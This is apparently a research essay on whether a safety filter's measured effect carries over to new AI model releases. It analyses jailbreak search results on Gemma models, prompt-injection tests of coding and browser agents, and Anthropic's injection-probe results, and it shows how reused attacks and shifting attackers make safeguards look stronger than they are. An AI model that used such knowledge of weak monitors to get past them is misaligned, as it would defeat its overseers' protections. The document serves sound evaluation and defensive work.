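Giving patients a placebo is often unethical when an effective drug exists, so researchers instead run an active-control trial, which compares a new drug with the established one. To compare the new drug with a placebo, they need the established drug's effect from older trials. Suppose 10% of patients on placebo had a stroke in those trials, compared with 5% on the established drug. In the new trial, the rates are 4% on the established drug and 4.4% on the new one. If the established drug still halves the risk, 8% would have had a stroke on placebo, so the new drug prevents 45% of strokes.

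The researchers collect new outcome data on both drugs, but they assume that the established drug has the same effect against placebo as before. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption. A developer relies on the same assumption when it tests only the protected version of a new release and calculates the unprotected rate from the old risk ratio. The assumption can fail in medicine when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, much as it can fail for a filter when attackers learn to get around it.

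Medical regulators account for this by discounting the old effect. They commonly start from the pessimistic end of its confidence interval and require the new drug to preserve a set fraction of that, often half. A developer could discount its filter's effect the same way. With 10,000 attempts per arm in the old test, the pessimistic end of the risk ratio is about 0.34, so the filter stops at least 66% of failures. Assuming it stops only half that share, 33%, would give a protected rate of about 4% on the new release. The best estimate would still be 1.8%, but basing the release decision on 4% would allow for the filter having lost much of its effect.

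Approving updated vaccines requires a bolder assumption, because the vaccine changes along with the virus. Manufacturers change the strains in flu vaccines in most years, and regulators generally don't ask for a new trial of whether the updated vaccine prevents illness. The manufacturer tests the new product's quality and strength. For updated COVID-19 vaccines, regulators also looked at antibody levels in people or animals. They assume a similar product, or a similar antibody response, will protect people about as well as before. The equivalent for a developer would be to retune a filter for new attacks, check that it flags them, and assume its effect on failures carries over.

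The usual measure of a vaccine's effectiveness is one minus the risk ratio, the same quantity that scaling holds constant for a filter. For flu vaccines, effectiveness varies widely from winter to winter, partly because the circulating virus can differ from the strains in the vaccine. Health agencies therefore re-estimate it each season by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people once the vaccine is in use.

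## The case for testing the protected model again

The direct alternative to scaling is to test the new model with its filter on. If a good test shows that 3% of attempts succeed, the scaled estimate of 1.8% is wrong, even if it seemed reasonable to assume a constant risk ratio.

### New outputs need new evidence

Reynolds (2026) gives a careful version of this view in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. The paper is about projectibility, meaning whether results from observed cases justify a particular claim about unobserved ones. The idea comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations always fit rival generalisations. A developer's old tests are equally consistent with the filter leaving 30% of failures on every model and with it leaving 30% on models released before September and 60% on later ones. To decide between these claims, the developer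 needs to test a later model or know how filters and models work.

Reynolds describes every result by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Two results connect only if all five match or separate evidence covers the difference. A new release changes both the object and the period, even if the product name stays the same. In an invented example, a law firm tests an AI research assistant on 200 requests about termination clauses, and one of the 200 memos still has a serious defect after lawyers review them. Reynolds treats this as support for using the current version but calls the same claim about a later build "unresolved" rather than false. The firm can freeze the version it tested or test again after an update.

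According to Reynolds, evaluators need to re-examine only the parts of the argument that an update affects, so they don't have to start from scratch with every release. Task definitions, rules for choosing cases, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged components can often carry over. Claims about the model's outputs need new evidence when the build changes materially. How much they need depends on the stakes, how well the evaluator understands the change and how broad the claim is. The developer with the filter could therefore keep its scenarios and grader but would have to run the new model.

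Testing only the unprotected arm partly meets this demand, because it produces new outputs but still takes the risk ratio from the old release. Reynolds shows how a similar step can go wrong when lawyers do the filtering. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of faulty drafts, averaged over several AI systems. The best systems mostly fail by leaving out a relevant case, which is hard to notice, while the worst invent citations, which any reviewer catches. The 90% is then too high for the best systems, even though the measurement was sound. A firm that checks the finished memos avoids this problem because it doesn't have to multiply one rate by another.

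Reynolds's examples are constructed, so they show that old results can mislead but not how often they do. Reynolds also defers to the theory of causal transportability for causal claims, which include claims about a filter's effect. An effect measured on an earlier model could therefore be applied to a later one if there is independent support for the assumptions involved. Deciding whether a change is "material" takes judgement, so it helps to know how much successive models differ.

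### Successive models fail in different ways

Three studies from 2026 ran the same tests on successive models. They show whether a safeguard would face the same kinds of failure on each model, but they do not measure a safeguard's effect, because none of them ran the tests both with and without one.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) studied Google's Gemma models, which anyone can download. Mitra used an automated search to build a set of attack prompts against each generation, then measured the share of each set that drew a harmful answer. Mitra also tried the same 400 prompts on every model. All figures are percentages.

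| Attacks that succeeded | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the search | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Of these, cybercrime | 70.4 | 47.2 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| Of these, misinformation | 7.4 | 16.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 |
| Fixed prompts | 5.2 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 4.6 |

Gemma 3 did worse than the generation before it, but the evidence for this is weak. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, with different random seeds. All three Gemma 3 runs (32.9% to 35.2%) were above every run for Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%) and Gemma 4 (7.5% to 14.8%). With so few runs, even this complete separation gives a p-value of 0.10, because 2 of the 20 possible ways to divide six runs into two groups of three are as extreme. The paper's first version reported p-values of 0.030 and 0.032, which Mitra withdrew because a fault in the code had produced them. The grader may also be unreliable,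 since a larger model that checked 46 answers the grader had labelled harmful agreed on only 34. The models also range in size from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so the differences in their results may not be due to generation alone.

The change in which kinds of attack succeed matters more for scaling. Mitra's seven categories count about equally in the totals, so a filter that blocked every cybercrime attack and nothing else would leave roughly 64% of the successful attacks on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but 98% on Gemma 4. Scaling from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 would have worked well, even though the unprotected rate nearly doubled. Scaling from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 would have predicted a protected rate of about 8% instead of 12%. Gemma 4 was much safer overall than Gemma 3, so a developer might be least inclined to test again at the step where the error occurs.

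Coding agents changed unevenly too. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 212 software tasks with a built-in danger, such as a tool description containing a request for passwords, and used programs to check whether harm occurred. Each task has a harmless twin, and a task counts only if the agent completes the twin in all four runs, so an agent can't look safe merely by being incompetent. The agent fails a task if it causes harm in any of four runs.

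The comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 covers 719 combinations of a task and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools. Only Opus 4.6 caused harm in 227 of them, and only Opus 4.8 did in seven. For two Qwen models of the same size, the corresponding counts were 310 and five out of 812. These counts support relying on an old result, since tasks that had been safe almost always stayed safe. Progress was much slower between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the 465 combinations in which both caused harm at least once, the average share of harmful runs fell only from 93.6% to 89.0%.

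But the two harm rates for Opus did not fall by the same factor. The share of tasks with harm fell by 40.4 percentage points for indirect attacks, which sit in files or other material that the agent reads, and by 20.6 points for direct attacks in the user's request. Opus 4.6 was clearly more vulnerable to indirect attacks than to direct ones, while Opus 4.8 was slightly less vulnerable to them. A safeguard that checks only what the agent reads, as Anthropic's injection probes do, could therefore have prevented a smaller share of the remaining failures on Opus 4.8 than on Opus 4.6.

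Feng and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive and do not attribute the differences to training. They also turned off permission checks in Claude Code, and approvals and the built-in sandbox in Codex, so their results are weak evidence of how those products behave with strict safeguards. One result supports testing the whole deployed product. GLM-5.3 caused harm in 28.4% of eligible tasks with one harness and 77.0% with another. Reasoning settings can also differ between harnesses, but users get the model, harness and settings together, and a test of the model alone could miss a difference that large.

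The third study concerns security flaws that models introduce into code without being asked to. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, had 32 models from seven families write 100 programs for each of 119 tasks. They followed each family through three successive versions and tested whether the programs worked and whether they withstood an attack. In every family, the newest flagship wrote working and secure code more often than the first. Between those two versions, however, three families had an increase in the number of tasks for which 50 attempts produced working code but no secure version. With a single attempt, the same families showed no significant change at that stage.

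Some flaws also came back. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing code that runs untrusted input as a program, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did it again. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek were more likely to write code that an attacker could overload, because they had replaced a plain text search with a more general one. A more capable model can thus introduce a flaw that a checker based on its predecessor's mistakes isn't designed to detect. Several types of flaw appear in only one or two tasks, so individual reversals are less certain than the overall trends. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun their security checks whenever they switch model versions.

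A steady average can also hide changes in individual results. Reynolds cites a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions without changing the models. In the median comparison, the overall score moved by 0.7 percentage points, while scores on individual questions moved by an average of 6.8.

### The test changes too

Scaling also requires a test that gives comparable results on both releases. When a developer retires a benchmark, the old result has no counterpart on the new release. The benchmark may have stopped being useful even earlier. If almost no attacks succeed on the old model, the temporal ratio has a denominator close to zero. A capability score near its maximum has too little room to rise proportionally. Anthropic rebuilt its influence-campaign test for Opus 5 in July 2026, but by the launch of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it thought the test "appears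 saturated" and classed the result as inconclusive.

Updating the test prompts breaks the assumption of a stable population. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic revised its longer test conversations about tracking and surveillance to keep up with "evolving threat vectors". A rise in failures after such a revision could come from the model or from harder prompts. The developer can separate the two by running the old model on the new prompts. Some results for older models in Anthropic's Opus 5 system card differ from those it first published because the evaluations have since changed. To carry over a safeguard's effect, though, Anthropic would need new results for the old model both with and without the safeguard. Outsiders may not be able to get either set of results. Santos de Moura and colleagues had to reuse published results for Gemini 1.5 Pro because Google no longer offers the model.

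A subtler problem arises when testers choose attacks by how well they worked on earlier models. Parikh and colleagues' method treats whatever it can't explain as noise that averages zero, and choosing attacks this way can violate that assumption. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks once each on the old model and keeps the 100 that succeed. Some of those succeeded by luck and would fail if repeated. The old model's attack success rate on the chosen attacks is 100% only because the tester dropped the failures, so even the same model would look safer in a second test. Attacks that exploit a quirk of the old model make the bias worse, because the new model may not share the quirk.

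The injection benchmark that Anthropic now uses shows both the problem and a partial remedy. Its 1,130 attacks come from a competition against several companies' models, and the benchmark's makers chose attacks that worked on many of them, which depend less on the quirks of one model. Still, Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the others, because that model was included in the competition. This selection also leaves out attacks that work only on a particular release.

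Attackers also adapt to the defence in place, so a filter can age in the way that the common-arm design rules out.

### A fresh test can use stale attacks

Defenders of scaling can reply that testing the protected model again has the same weakness if the developer reuses its old attacks, and Mitra's results support them. When Mitra replayed attacks found on other generations against Gemma 4, only 1.4% to 2.8% succeeded, compared with 12.3% of those from a new search. A developer who reran the old attacks would be measuring the new model directly, perhaps with a narrow confidence interval, but would still understate its vulnerability to new attacks by a factor of four or more.

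Replaying old attacks can even indicate the wrong direction of change. In new searches, the attack success rate rose from 19.0% on Gemma 2 to 33.7% on Gemma 3, a ratio of about 1.8. But replayed attacks from other generations succeeded on Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. Someone who found attacks on Gemma 2 and replayed them on Gemma 3 would have calculated a ratio between about 0.24 and 0.35 and concluded that the newer model was much safer.

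The 400 fixed prompts did better, although they were older than any of the searches. Their success rate rose by a factor of 2.2 from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, then fell on Gemma 4 to 0.41 times the Gemma 3 rate. The corresponding factors for the new searches were 1.8 and 0.37. Mitra ran the fixed prompts only once per model, so the close agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that selecting attacks on one model distorts the estimate more than the attacks' age does. However, the fixed prompts found far fewer failures than the searches did, and developers may have trained newer models on public test material, a possibility that Santos de Moura and colleagues raise about their own coding tasks.

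The case for testing again is strongest when testers look for new attacks on the new release while its safeguards are running. This takes more work than replaying a stored list of old attacks, though the list is still useful for checking whether old weaknesses have returned. A report of results from old attacks alone should state where the attacks came from, since those results mainly show whether the new model resists what worked before.

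### Changes that nobody announces

So far, a new release has been the signal to reconsider the old figure, but providers can also change a model, its system prompt or its filters without announcing a release. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the term "silent updates" for changes that materially affect what users get but that the provider hasn't publicly linked to a named version and a date. They examined the public documents and interfaces of nine companies that sell access to their own models.

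Seven of the nine providers publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one the company tested. Only two flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Five document a way to request a fixed version of a model. Other model names may be aliases, which the provider can point at a new model. The alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases in 19 months. DeepSeek listed them in its public notes, but a customer who watched only the name would have seen no change.

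Models with the same name can also have different safeguards on different services. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI models by default, but OpenAI's own service does not use those filters. A failure rate measured on one service may therefore be wrong for the other, even on the same day.

Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose, which doesn't show how often companies make undisclosed changes. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall also note that regulations use the terms "material" or "substantial" changes without making clear when a new evaluation is due. They propose a full re-evaluation after a large shift in capabilities or refusals, updated documentation after a smaller drift in behaviour, and disclosure whenever a component such as a filter or system prompt changes. Their suggested thresholds are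 only illustrations.

A developer knows when it has changed its own system and can test after each material change. Customers and regulators often don't know, so they would have to test at regular intervals. They usually can't switch off the provider's filter, so they can't test the unprotected model and scale from that result. They can only test the protected product, which would show a change in its failure rate but not whether the model or the filter caused it. Even this testing may breach the provider's terms of service. Six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking directly or restrict competing uses in language that could cover benchmarking.

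## Whether the effect scales with the unprotected failure rate

Outsiders can check the common-arm design using Anthropic's prompt injection results for successive models, with and without safeguards. They can multiply one model's risk ratio by a later model's unprotected rate and compare the result with the later model's measured protected rate. The measured rates below are Anthropic's. The predictions and standard errors are new calculations from those rates, and Anthropic has not endorsed them.

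In coding tests against one attacker, the probes' effect scaled with the unprotected failure rate on most models. But in browser tests, the protected rate was often several times higher or lower than predicted, and the pattern also did not hold in coding tests against a stronger attacker.

### Coding tests

The source model is Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Its failure rate was 2.09% of attempts with probes and 7.03% without, a risk ratio of 0.297. The table applies that ratio to three later models, using the rates in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. Rates are percentages of attempts, and effects are in percentage points.

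| Model | Unprotected | Protected, predicted | Protected, measured | Effect, predicted | Effect, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The match is very close for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, even though their unprotected rates were less than a tenth of the source's, but some of that closeness is luck. Out of 8,000 attempts (200 at each of 40 scenarios), Sonnet 5 had about 25 successful attacks without probes and 7 with them. With counts that small, its true risk ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

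Older models failed more often, so their ratios are more precise. These figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 and involve the same attacker.

| Model | Extended thinking | Unprotected (%) | Protected (%) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | On | 12.71 | 2.99 | 0.24 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 45.26 | 8.70 | 0.19 |
| Opus 4.7 | On | 2.34 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Opus 4.7 | Off | 10.43 | 1.76 | 0.17 |
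| Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03 | 2.09 | 0.30 |
| Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.44 | 4.11 | 0.24 |

The unprotected rate varies nineteenfold across these rows, while the risk ratio stays between 0.17 and 0.30. This is the best support for scaling in any of Anthropic's results. (Gray Swan trained the attacker partly on Sonnet 4.6, which inflates that model's failure rates but need not affect the ratio.)

Even a ratio this steady can produce a sizeable error. Scaling the result for Opus 4.7 with thinking on to Opus 4.8 would have predicted a protected rate of 1.3%. The measured rate was 2.09%, so about 60% more attacks got through than predicted. The same error is proportionally smaller for the effect, predicted at 5.7 points and measured at 4.9, because the effect is the larger number. Anthropic called the higher protected rate a slight regression and said that Opus 4.8 struck a better balance between robustness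 and false alarms.

Scaling also requires a source model that sometimes fails without the safeguard. VentureBeat reported, citing the Opus 4.6 system card, that no injection succeeded in the coding test even without safeguards, so that test provided no risk ratio to apply to a later model. Anthropic then had Gray Swan train the stronger attacker used for the tables above, and warned readers not to compare the new results with those in earlier cards.

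Gray Swan found that the Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed thinking, so they are better treated as repeat runs with thinking. In those runs, probes cut the rate from 0.41% to 0.18% on Opus 5 and from 0.29% to 0.13% on Sonnet 5. Applying the Opus 4.8 ratio gives predicted rates of 0.12% and 0.09%, so both measured rates were about 50% higher than predicted.

Anthropic published corrected figures in September 2026, in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. With thinking actually off, Sonnet 5 failed in 0.15% of attempts without probes (about 12 successful attacks) and 0.20% with them (about 16). Applying the ratio for Opus 4.8 without thinking would have predicted about 3 successful attacks with probes, not 16.

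Predictions for whole scenarios are less accurate. A scenario counts as lost if a single attack succeeds. The predictions are based on Opus 4.8 with thinking, where probes reduced the number of lost scenarios to 65% of the number without probes.

| Model | Scenarios lost without probes | With probes, predicted | With probes, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 8 of 40 | 5.2 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | 7 of 40 | 4.6 | 5 |
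| Opus 5 | 13 of 40 | 8.5 | 4 |

The share of attempts that succeed can change a great deal while the number of lost scenarios stays the same. On Sonnet 4.6 without thinking, probes stopped four fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still got through at least once in all 40 scenarios.

### When a few scenarios supply most of the failures

Mythos 5 is the clear miss in the coding results, but how much weight it deserves depends on whether we treat the attempts as independent. A standard error based on 8,000 attempts assumes they are. But attempts at the same scenario share a task and tools, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

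Mythos 5's 36 or so unprotected failures came from only 8 of the 40 scenarios. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, 36 failures would be expected to fall in about 24 of them. Failures were even more concentrated in the computer-use test, where all of Opus 5's failures with thinking on came from one of the 14 scenarios, both with and without probes. The fall from 0.54% to 0.25% of attempts was therefore a fall from about 15 successful attacks to 7 in that scenario.

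To allow for this clustering, one can treat the scenarios as a sample of all the situations in which the model might work. With $J$ scenarios, the standard error of the total number of failures is then about

$$\sqrt{J\,s^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the failure counts between scenarios. For 36 independent failures, the standard error would be 6. If the 36 failures are spread evenly over 8 scenarios, it is about 11.5, and any less even spread makes it larger still. Running more attempts at the same 40 scenarios would hardly reduce it, whereas adding new scenarios would.

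For Mythos 5 with probes, scaling predicts 11 successful attacks, and Anthropic's rate implies 33. The gap is 3.7 standard errors if all attempts are independent. Allowing for clustering by scenario reduces it to about 2.4, or less if a couple of scenarios account for most of the failures. The 3.7 figure applies to these 40 scenarios alone, where the prediction almost certainly failed. We can be less sure that it would fail for coding tasks in general.

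On Mythos 5, the number of lost scenarios unexpectedly rose from 8 without probes to 11 with them. Anthropic checked this rise with a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the "with" and "without" labels within each scenario to see how often chance alone produces such a difference. The p-value was about 0.45, so there is no real sign that the probes did harm. The extra scenarios had gone from no successes in 200 attempts to one. However, the test only checks whether the probes had any effect, so it doesn't show whether they removed 70% of failures, as scaling predicts.

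The bias bound of Parikh and colleagues shows how little it takes to upset a prediction at such low rates. For the step from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, the temporal ratio is $0.45/7.03=0.064$ and the source effect is 0.70 times the anchor arm's mean, so

$$|\text{bias}|\le\gamma\,(1+0.064)(2+0.70)\approx 2.9\,\gamma .$$

The predicted effect is 0.32 points, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 0.21 even if we ignore clustering. The breakdown value is therefore $0.21/2.9$, or about 0.07 points, which is six attempts in 8,000. A departure from strict proportionality of this size could remove the evidence that probes help at all on Mythos 5. By the same formula, the error in scaling from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 implies a misfit of at least 0.07 points, so departures this large occur in this test.

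### Computer-use tests

In the computer-use test, the model operates a graphical interface, and Shade gets 200 attempts at each of the 14 scenarios. Anthropic used the same attacker in the cards for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, so the results for those releases are comparable.

Opus 4.7 with thinking failed in 0.46% of attempts without safeguards and 0.61% with them, or about 13 and 17 successful attacks. The difference is well within chance, but it gives a risk ratio of 1.33. Applying that ratio to Opus 4.8, which had an unprotected rate of 7.14%, would have predicted a rise to 9.5% with safeguards, but they lowered the rate to 5.11%. The results without thinking lead to the same mistake, with a predicted rate of 8.0% and a measured rate of 3.75%. Both predictions were wrong because a model that almost never fails produces too few failures to measure a safeguard's effect.

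Opus 4.8 is a better source for the risk ratio because it failed about 200 times in the unprotected run. The table uses its risk ratio of 0.72 for scaling, and all models had thinking on.

| Model | Unprotected (%) | Protected, predicted (%) | Protected, measured (%) | Effect, predicted | Effect, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25 | 1.61 | 1.46 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
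| Opus 5 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

All three protected rates were lower than predicted, by at most 0.15 points. The safeguards were much weaker here than in the coding test, leaving 72% of the failures on Opus 4.8 rather than 30%. A ratio from one kind of task would therefore not have predicted the protected rates on the other.

The corrected runs without thinking fit proportional scaling less well. Scaling from Opus 4.8 predicts a protected failure rate of 2.9% for Sonnet 5, where Anthropic measured 1.04%, and 2.2% for Opus 5, where it measured 3.29%. The risk ratio was 0.21 for Sonnet 5 and 0.92 for Opus 5, but both ratios are very uncertain because failures occurred in at most 7 of the 14 scenarios.

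Scenario counts are too coarse to show whether the effect scales with the unprotected failure rate. According to VentureBeat, 78.6% of attacks on Opus 4.6 had succeeded by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which corresponds to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. In Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5, the count for Sonnet 4.6 rises from 6 scenarios without safeguards to 9 with them, although the safeguards halved the share of successful attempts.

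### Browser tests

Anthropic's 2026 browser test has 129 scenarios with up to ten attempts at each, so no single scenario can dominate the result. Professional attackers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran the same attacks against the other models. The next table lists the models in order of launch, with thinking on, and gives a prediction of each protected rate based on the model launched just before it. The safeguards are the ones Anthropic had deployed in its products at the time.

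| Model | Unprotected (%) | Protected, predicted (%) | Protected, measured (%) | Effect, predicted | Effect, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7 | – | 23.6 | – | 27.1 |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0 | 16.3 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 35.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 28.2 | 31.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 29.2 | 23.2 |

Only the first prediction is close. The next two are about four and seven times too high, and the last is about fourteen times too low.

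The step from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 is the most informative comparison. The two models failed at almost the same rate without safeguards, so scaling the old result gives nearly the same prediction as leaving it unchanged. With either method, a developer would have expected about one attack in 200 to get through, but one in 15 did. Clustering cannot explain the difference. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded in 25 of the 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 and in 5 against Opus 4.8, a gap of about four standard errors even if each scenario counts only once.

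The protected rates of the later models missed their predictions by 3 to 12 points, and test noise alone does not explain this, because repeat measurements differ by only about a point or less. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 gives protected rates of 24.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.0% for Mythos Preview, compared with 23.6% and 2.4% in the card for Opus 4.8. However, "the same safeguards" may not have been the same on each model, since Anthropic trains its probes on a model's internal activity.

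After seeing the 6.5%, Anthropic developed an updated set of safeguards and tested them on the same 129 scenarios rather than relying on a scaled estimate. With thinking on, the remaining failure rate was 1.16% on Sonnet 4.6, 0.08% on Opus 4.8 and zero on Mythos 5. Scaling predicts the effect of these safeguards very well. Scaling from Sonnet 4.6 gives an effect of 30.8 points for Opus 4.8 and 29.0 for Mythos 5, and the measured effects were 31.4 and 29.7.

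That success is nearly guaranteed for a safeguard that stops almost all failures, because its effect is nearly equal to the unprotected rate on any model. The result supports the claim that the safeguard stops almost all failures, but it is little evidence of whether the few that remain stay the same proportion of unprotected failures. On Opus 4.8, scaling predicts a protected rate of 0.7%, nine times the measured rate. The developer may not mind that error, because both rates are low and the prediction erred on the side of caution.

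### A second safeguard as the anchor

The browser results can also test the replicated-trial design, which takes the temporal ratio from another safeguard's effect. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for four models, each tested without safeguards, with the safeguards from the first release of its browser extension, and with an improved set. The attacker combined many known injection techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The rates are percentages of the attacks each model encountered.

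| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

Suppose Anthropic had tested the improved safeguards only on Sonnet 4.5, where they reduced the failure rate by 11.9 points, and wanted to estimate their effect on Opus 4.5. The unprotected failure rate was 13.8% on Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% on Opus 4.5, which gives a temporal ratio of $8.0/13.8=0.58$. Multiplying 11.9 by this ratio gives a common-arm estimate of 6.9 points, and the measured effect was 6.6. For Haiku 4.5, the same method predicts 10.3 points, and the measured effect was 9.6.

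The old safeguards work in much the same way as the improved ones, but using them as the anchor in the replicated-trial design underestimates the improved safeguards' effect on Opus 4.5 by about three quarters. The old safeguards' effect was 3.0 points on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4 on Opus 4.5, a ratio of 0.13. Multiplying the improved safeguards' effect on Sonnet 4.5 by this ratio gives a transported effect of $11.9\times0.13$, or 1.6 points.

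The anchor was too weak for this apparently serious failure to be informative. Each rate in the table is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. Assuming 2,700 in each arm, the anchor's effects are 3.0 ± 0.9 and 0.4 ± 0.7 points, so the sign of the second is unknown. The transported effect is 1.6 ± 2.9 points, and its 95% interval of about −4 to 7 includes the measured 6.6. Clustering by environment would widen the interval further, since 2,700 attempts at 100 per environment cover only about 27 environments. Measuring an effect of 0.4 points to within 0.1 would take about 144,000 attempts in each arm, far more than a direct test of the improved safeguards needs.

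With results for all three arms on both models, one can also check whether each arm's result changed by the same factor from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

| Arm | Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Opus 4.5 (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 13.8 | 8.0 | 0.58 ± 0.05 |
| Old safeguards | 10.8 | 7.6 | 0.70 ± 0.06 |
| Improved safeguards | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.74 ± 0.16 |

Comparing the first two ratios gives $Q\approx2.6$, below the 3.84 needed to reject a common factor, and a single ratio of about 0.63 would fit all three arms fairly well. But a difference too small to detect can still matter. With the old-safeguards arm as the anchor, the common-arm estimate for Opus 4.5 is $11.9\times0.70$, or 8.4 points, which is impossible because the model fails in only 8.0% of attempts without safeguards.

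The 2026 browser results are a fairer test of the replicated-trial design because the older safeguards had large effects there. The Mythos 5 card reports results from all three arms for each model, so the older safeguards can serve as the anchor for predicting the effect of the updated ones.

| Step | Anchor effect, source and target | Replicated-trial estimate | Common-arm estimate | Measured effect |
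|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8 | 26.0 and 31.0 | 59.1 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 | 31.0 and 23.2 | 23.5 | 29.6 | 29.7 |

Noise does not explain the error this time. The first estimate is nearly twice the unprotected rate of Opus 4.8, so it is also impossible. The older safeguards removed 51% of failures on Sonnet 4.6 and 98% on Opus 4.8. Their effect grew because they worked better, and the method wrongly treated this as a change that every safeguard would share. The updated safeguards had almost no room for a similar improvement. In Parikh and colleagues' results, the replicated-trial design had the advantage of an anchor identical to the target. Here the anchor is a different but closely related treatment, and the common-arm design does better on both steps.

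### A stronger attacker

The September card also has results from a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions attack the same 40 coding scenarios, so the table shows how a model's risk ratio depends on the attacker. All the models have thinking on.

| Model | Earlier attacker (%) | Risk ratio | Stronger attacker (%) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
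| Fable 5 | 9.70 to 2.42 | 0.25 | 86.87 to 34.09 | 0.39 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30 to 0.09 | 0.30 | 19.47 to 15.76 | 0.81 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68 to 0.39 | 0.15 | 90.93 to 18.21 | 0.20 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26 to 2.05 | 0.22 | 56.87 to 12.80 | 0.23 |

The ratios against the earlier attacker lie between 0.15 and 0.30, similar to those in the cards from earlier in the year. Against the stronger attacker, they range from 0.20 to 0.81. Applying Sonnet 5's ratio to Opus 5 would predict a protected rate of 74%, but the measured rate was 18%. Applying Opus 5's ratio to Fable 5.1 would predict 11.4%, close to the measured 12.8%.

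However, the model named in a row did not always answer the requests itself, because Anthropic left on the classifiers that pass suspicious cybersecurity requests to an older model, as it does in its products. Against the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5, 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1, 57% of those sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5. This explains why Opus 5's unprotected rate is 2.68% here but 0.56% in its own card, where no other model answered for it.

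The substitution makes the agreement in the first column of ratios less impressive, because three of the four rows partly or almost wholly describe Opus 4.8. The Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 rows amount to accidental repeat measurements of that model. Their ratios are 0.25 and 0.22, compared with 0.30 in the original test, so a developer should expect differences of this size even when the model has hardly changed.

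Fable 5.1's ratio barely changed between attackers, although its unprotected rate rose sixfold. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came from requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. So on Opus 4.8, the probes seem to catch about the same share of successful attacks from either attacker.

Sonnet 5 was tested directly rather than through a substitute model, and its ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.81. The first figure is based on about 24 successful attacks without probes and 7 with them, and the second on about 1,560 and 1,260. The small counts behind the first figure may explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it, since the difference is about four standard errors if attempts are independent. With Sonnet 5's thinking turned off, the probes had even less effect against the stronger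 attacker, lowering the attack success rate only from 40.30% to 37.51%.

Sonnet 5 was one of the two close matches in the first table of predictions. Its risk ratio of 0.30 from the earlier attacker would have predicted a rate of 5.8% for the same model with probes against the stronger attacker, but the measured rate was 15.8%. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker more of a stress test than a realistic threat, but plans to make it the main coding benchmark. Risk ratios from the earlier attacker will then predict results on later releases poorly.

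## Which measure of effect to carry over

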